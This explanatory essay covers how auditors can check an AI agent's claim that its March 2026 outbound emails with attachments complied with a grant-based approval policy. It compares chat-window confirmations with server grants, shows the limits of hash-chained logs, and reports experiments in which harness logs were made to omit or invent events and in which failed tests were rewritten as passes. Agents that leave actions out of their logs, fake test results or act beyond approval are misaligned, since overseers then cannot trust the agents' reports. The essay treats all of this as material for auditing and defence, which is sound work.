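The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. For each such email, the policy requires a *grant*, a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash (a digest of the file), and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the email is sent. The firm's original statement also covered emails without attachments.

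Three logs are relevant to the claim, and a different system writes each one. The agent logs its own actions, the authorization server logs grants, and the mail gateway logs deliveries. The gateway also computes the hash of each attachment itself.

The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that one email within its scope broke the policy. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every such email and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. Zhao and colleagues apply this rule to five states of the evidence:

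| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which lets it email any address and includes an approval step | The March claim is undecidable |
| B | For email tx-19, all three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and the server logged a person's approval | This email met P-7 |
| C | For tx-23, the agent logged a confirmation in its chat window and the gateway logged the delivery, but the server's complete log has no grant | This email violated P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
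| D | For tx-31, the agent's log names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The gateway logged four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log has only three, and the server has no grant for the fourth | Undecidable for the fourth email |

State A shows only how the firm set up the agent, not what the agent sent. In state B, the server logged the approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email at 10:02:14 and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. The approval came before the email, and the recipient and hash match. An auditor can therefore accept this email without relying on the agent's explanation, but would have to match every other delivery in March in the same way before calling the claim supported.

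No grant appears in the log in either state C or state D, but only C shows a violation. In C, the server's log is complete for the period when someone could have issued a grant, so the absence of one is evidence that nobody did. In D, a storage migration destroyed the part of the log that might have held the grant. The auditor can fault the firm for losing those records but can't conclude that the email was unapproved.

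In state E, nobody has established who sent the fourth email, because people can also use the agent's account. The claim doesn't cover the email if a person sent it. If the agent sent it and the server's log is complete, the email has no grant and violates P-7. A gateway that recorded which program sent each email could settle the question.

Zhao and colleagues made up these records for teaching, and nobody has yet tested whether auditors who use the method reach more accurate verdicts.

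### Why a confirmation is not a grant

The email in state C went to press@example.net. According to the agent's log, a user named Alvarez confirmed it in the chat window on 6 March. The entry also lists the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent's software wrote the whole entry, so although Alvarez may have clicked "yes", no independent record shows that Alvarez saw those details.

The difference matters most when something changes after the approval. Suppose Alvarez approves sending a two-page summary to the firm's outside lawyer, but the agent attaches the whole client folder instead. The grant contains the hash of the summary, and the gateway computes a different hash for the file it delivers, so an auditor can see the mismatch. If the only evidence is a logged click on "Send email?", the record looks the same whichever file was sent.

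Zhao and colleagues take the distinction from a draft by a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. According to the draft, local confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be tied to a grant from the authorization server. But P-7, not the draft, makes tx-23 a violation, and another firm could write a policy that accepts a click in the chat window.

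A genuine permission from a server can also be too broad. Fortune (2026) describes how an agent can use a valid access token to make a purchase under a standing authorization that the user gave weeks earlier. The token proves that the agent had access to the shop, but not that the user wanted this purchase. *Authorization you build*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin, gives a stricter rule: "Approval binds one exact effect to one exact state, never a goal." The slides also advise checking the conditions again when the action runs.

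Approvals can be bound to arguments without prompting a person for every email. Under P-7, one grant can list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve them together. Fewer prompts could help keep people attentive, given that Claude Code users accepted 93% of manual prompts in Anthropic's count. But even a perfect grant doesn't show that Alvarez read the documents or understood the consequences.

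Zhao and colleagues also suggest having the gateway check for a matching grant before it delivers an email. With that check, the gateway would have stopped tx-23 instead of only providing evidence against it a month later.

### Why supporting a claim is harder than contradicting it

One bad email is enough to contradict the March claim, but good emails can support it only if the auditor knows that no emails are missing. Zhao and colleagues prove this, assuming that the agent and the team that runs it may leave actions out of their log but never invent any, and that other record-keepers, such as the mail gateway, are accurate and outside the team's control.

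The proofs compare two possible histories that leave identical records. If the claim is true in one history and false in the other, an auditor who has only those records must answer "undecidable", because "supported" and "contradicted" would each be wrong in one of the histories.

Suppose the agent sent emails a and b, both with valid grants, and logged both. If it had also sent c without a grant and not logged it, the log would be identical. Establishing *coverage* therefore requires evidence that would reveal an unlogged action, such as the log of a gateway that every external email must pass through.

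The same argument applies to authorization. If the independent records show that a person approved an email but don't show which attachment they approved, the person may have approved the file that was sent or a different one. Those records can't establish whether the agent followed a policy that requires approval of the exact attachment.

Records can contradict a claim of compliance even when they are too incomplete to confirm it. If they show that the agent sent an email covered by P-7, and the complete grant log has no matching grant, then a violation occurred, regardless of what other missing records contain.

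These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. For example, an agent with a web browser might upload the file through a website, and the mail gateway would have no record of it. The assumption that the agent's log contains no invented entries also matters in state C, because people share the agent's account and only the agent's own entry attributes tx-23 to the agent. Few firms would invent evidence against themselves, but faulty software might log a false entry.

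### What a signed log leaves out

Vendors often offer signed, hash-chained logs as audit trails. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is entry i, and H is the hash function. To verify the log, an auditor recomputes every hash and compares it with the stored one. If someone has altered entry 2, its hash and all later hashes no longer match. A signature on the final hash shows whose key signed the log.

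Suppose the agent sends emails a, b and c but never writes an entry for c. The software computes h₁ from a and h₂ from b, then signs h₂. Every hash matches and the signature is valid, because the chain never included c. Numbering the entries doesn't help if the software assigns a number only when it writes an entry.

Giving an outside party a copy of the latest hash from time to time helps expose deleted entries. Otherwise, a firm could delete the entry for c, recompute the chain and sign it again. A copy made after the software logged c won't match the new chain. But if the software never logged c, the copy will match the incomplete log. Auditors therefore have to test *integrity*, which means that nobody has changed the entries, separately from *completeness*, which means that every event has an entry.

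Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, proposes a simple measure of how complete a log is:

C = M / N

N is the number of events that should be in the log, and M is the number of those with a validated record. N has to come from an independent source. If the agent in state E sent all four emails, the gateway's count gives C = 3/4. An auditor who took N from the agent's own log would get 3/3 and miss the unlogged email. Brömme warns that even C = 1 shows only that the expected events are in the log, since N doesn't count events nobody expected.

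### Testing a second record

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding tool, and then made the tool write false logs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. All 28 false logs passed the hash chain check.

Logs can be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but it saved neither the original reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of 28 logs in one set of runs lacked tool calls that the model had made, and an auditor reading them would see no sign of a rejection.

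None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework's own software. Reading the logs carefully is a poor substitute for such a record. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the logs that the researchers had altered and 5% of the unaltered ones, while panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the unaltered ones.

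The proposed remedy is a second log, written by a separate process that the harness can't control. It records all messages between the harness and the model, along with every program started and every file changed. Software then compares the two logs. An event found only in the second log was omitted from the harness's log, and one found only in the harness's log was invented or altered.

For the strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before any of the runs. The software caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered logs. In an earlier test on more log formats, it caught 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs until the researchers added exceptions, some of which they wrote after reading those logs.

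The outside log needs to record actions as well as messages. In another experiment, the harness changed failed software tests to passes before the results reached the model or the message log, so both received false results. The outside process had logged the test program's exit codes separately, and these exposed all 11 false results.

The firm running the agent could still rewrite the outside log. Dai and colleagues therefore compared it with the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched. Some providers may not offer such copies, and no task lasted more than seven minutes, so longer work is untested. A log like this could expose an agent that acts first and asks permission later, but it wouldn't show whether a person had approved the exact email. An auditor would still need the authorization server's log to check that.

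### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao and colleagues, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I. The EU set these dates in an amending regulation of July 2026.

The duty applies only to high-risk agents, and many agents will fall outside it because that status depends on an agent's use or the product it belongs to. For the agents it covers, Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. The requirement to record events doesn't by itself require a second record outside the agent's control, so a firm could have a logging system and still be unable to support its claim about the March emails.

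Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. An international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by September 2026, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. Zhao and colleagues had not been able to read either. The internet draft on agent authorization lists minimum fields for an audit record, but they include only the action requested, not details such as the recipient. Nian and colleagues' proposition implies that a log with only those fields would leave P-7 undecidable for every email.

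Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A log of their clicks on "approve" is not evidence that they could do either.
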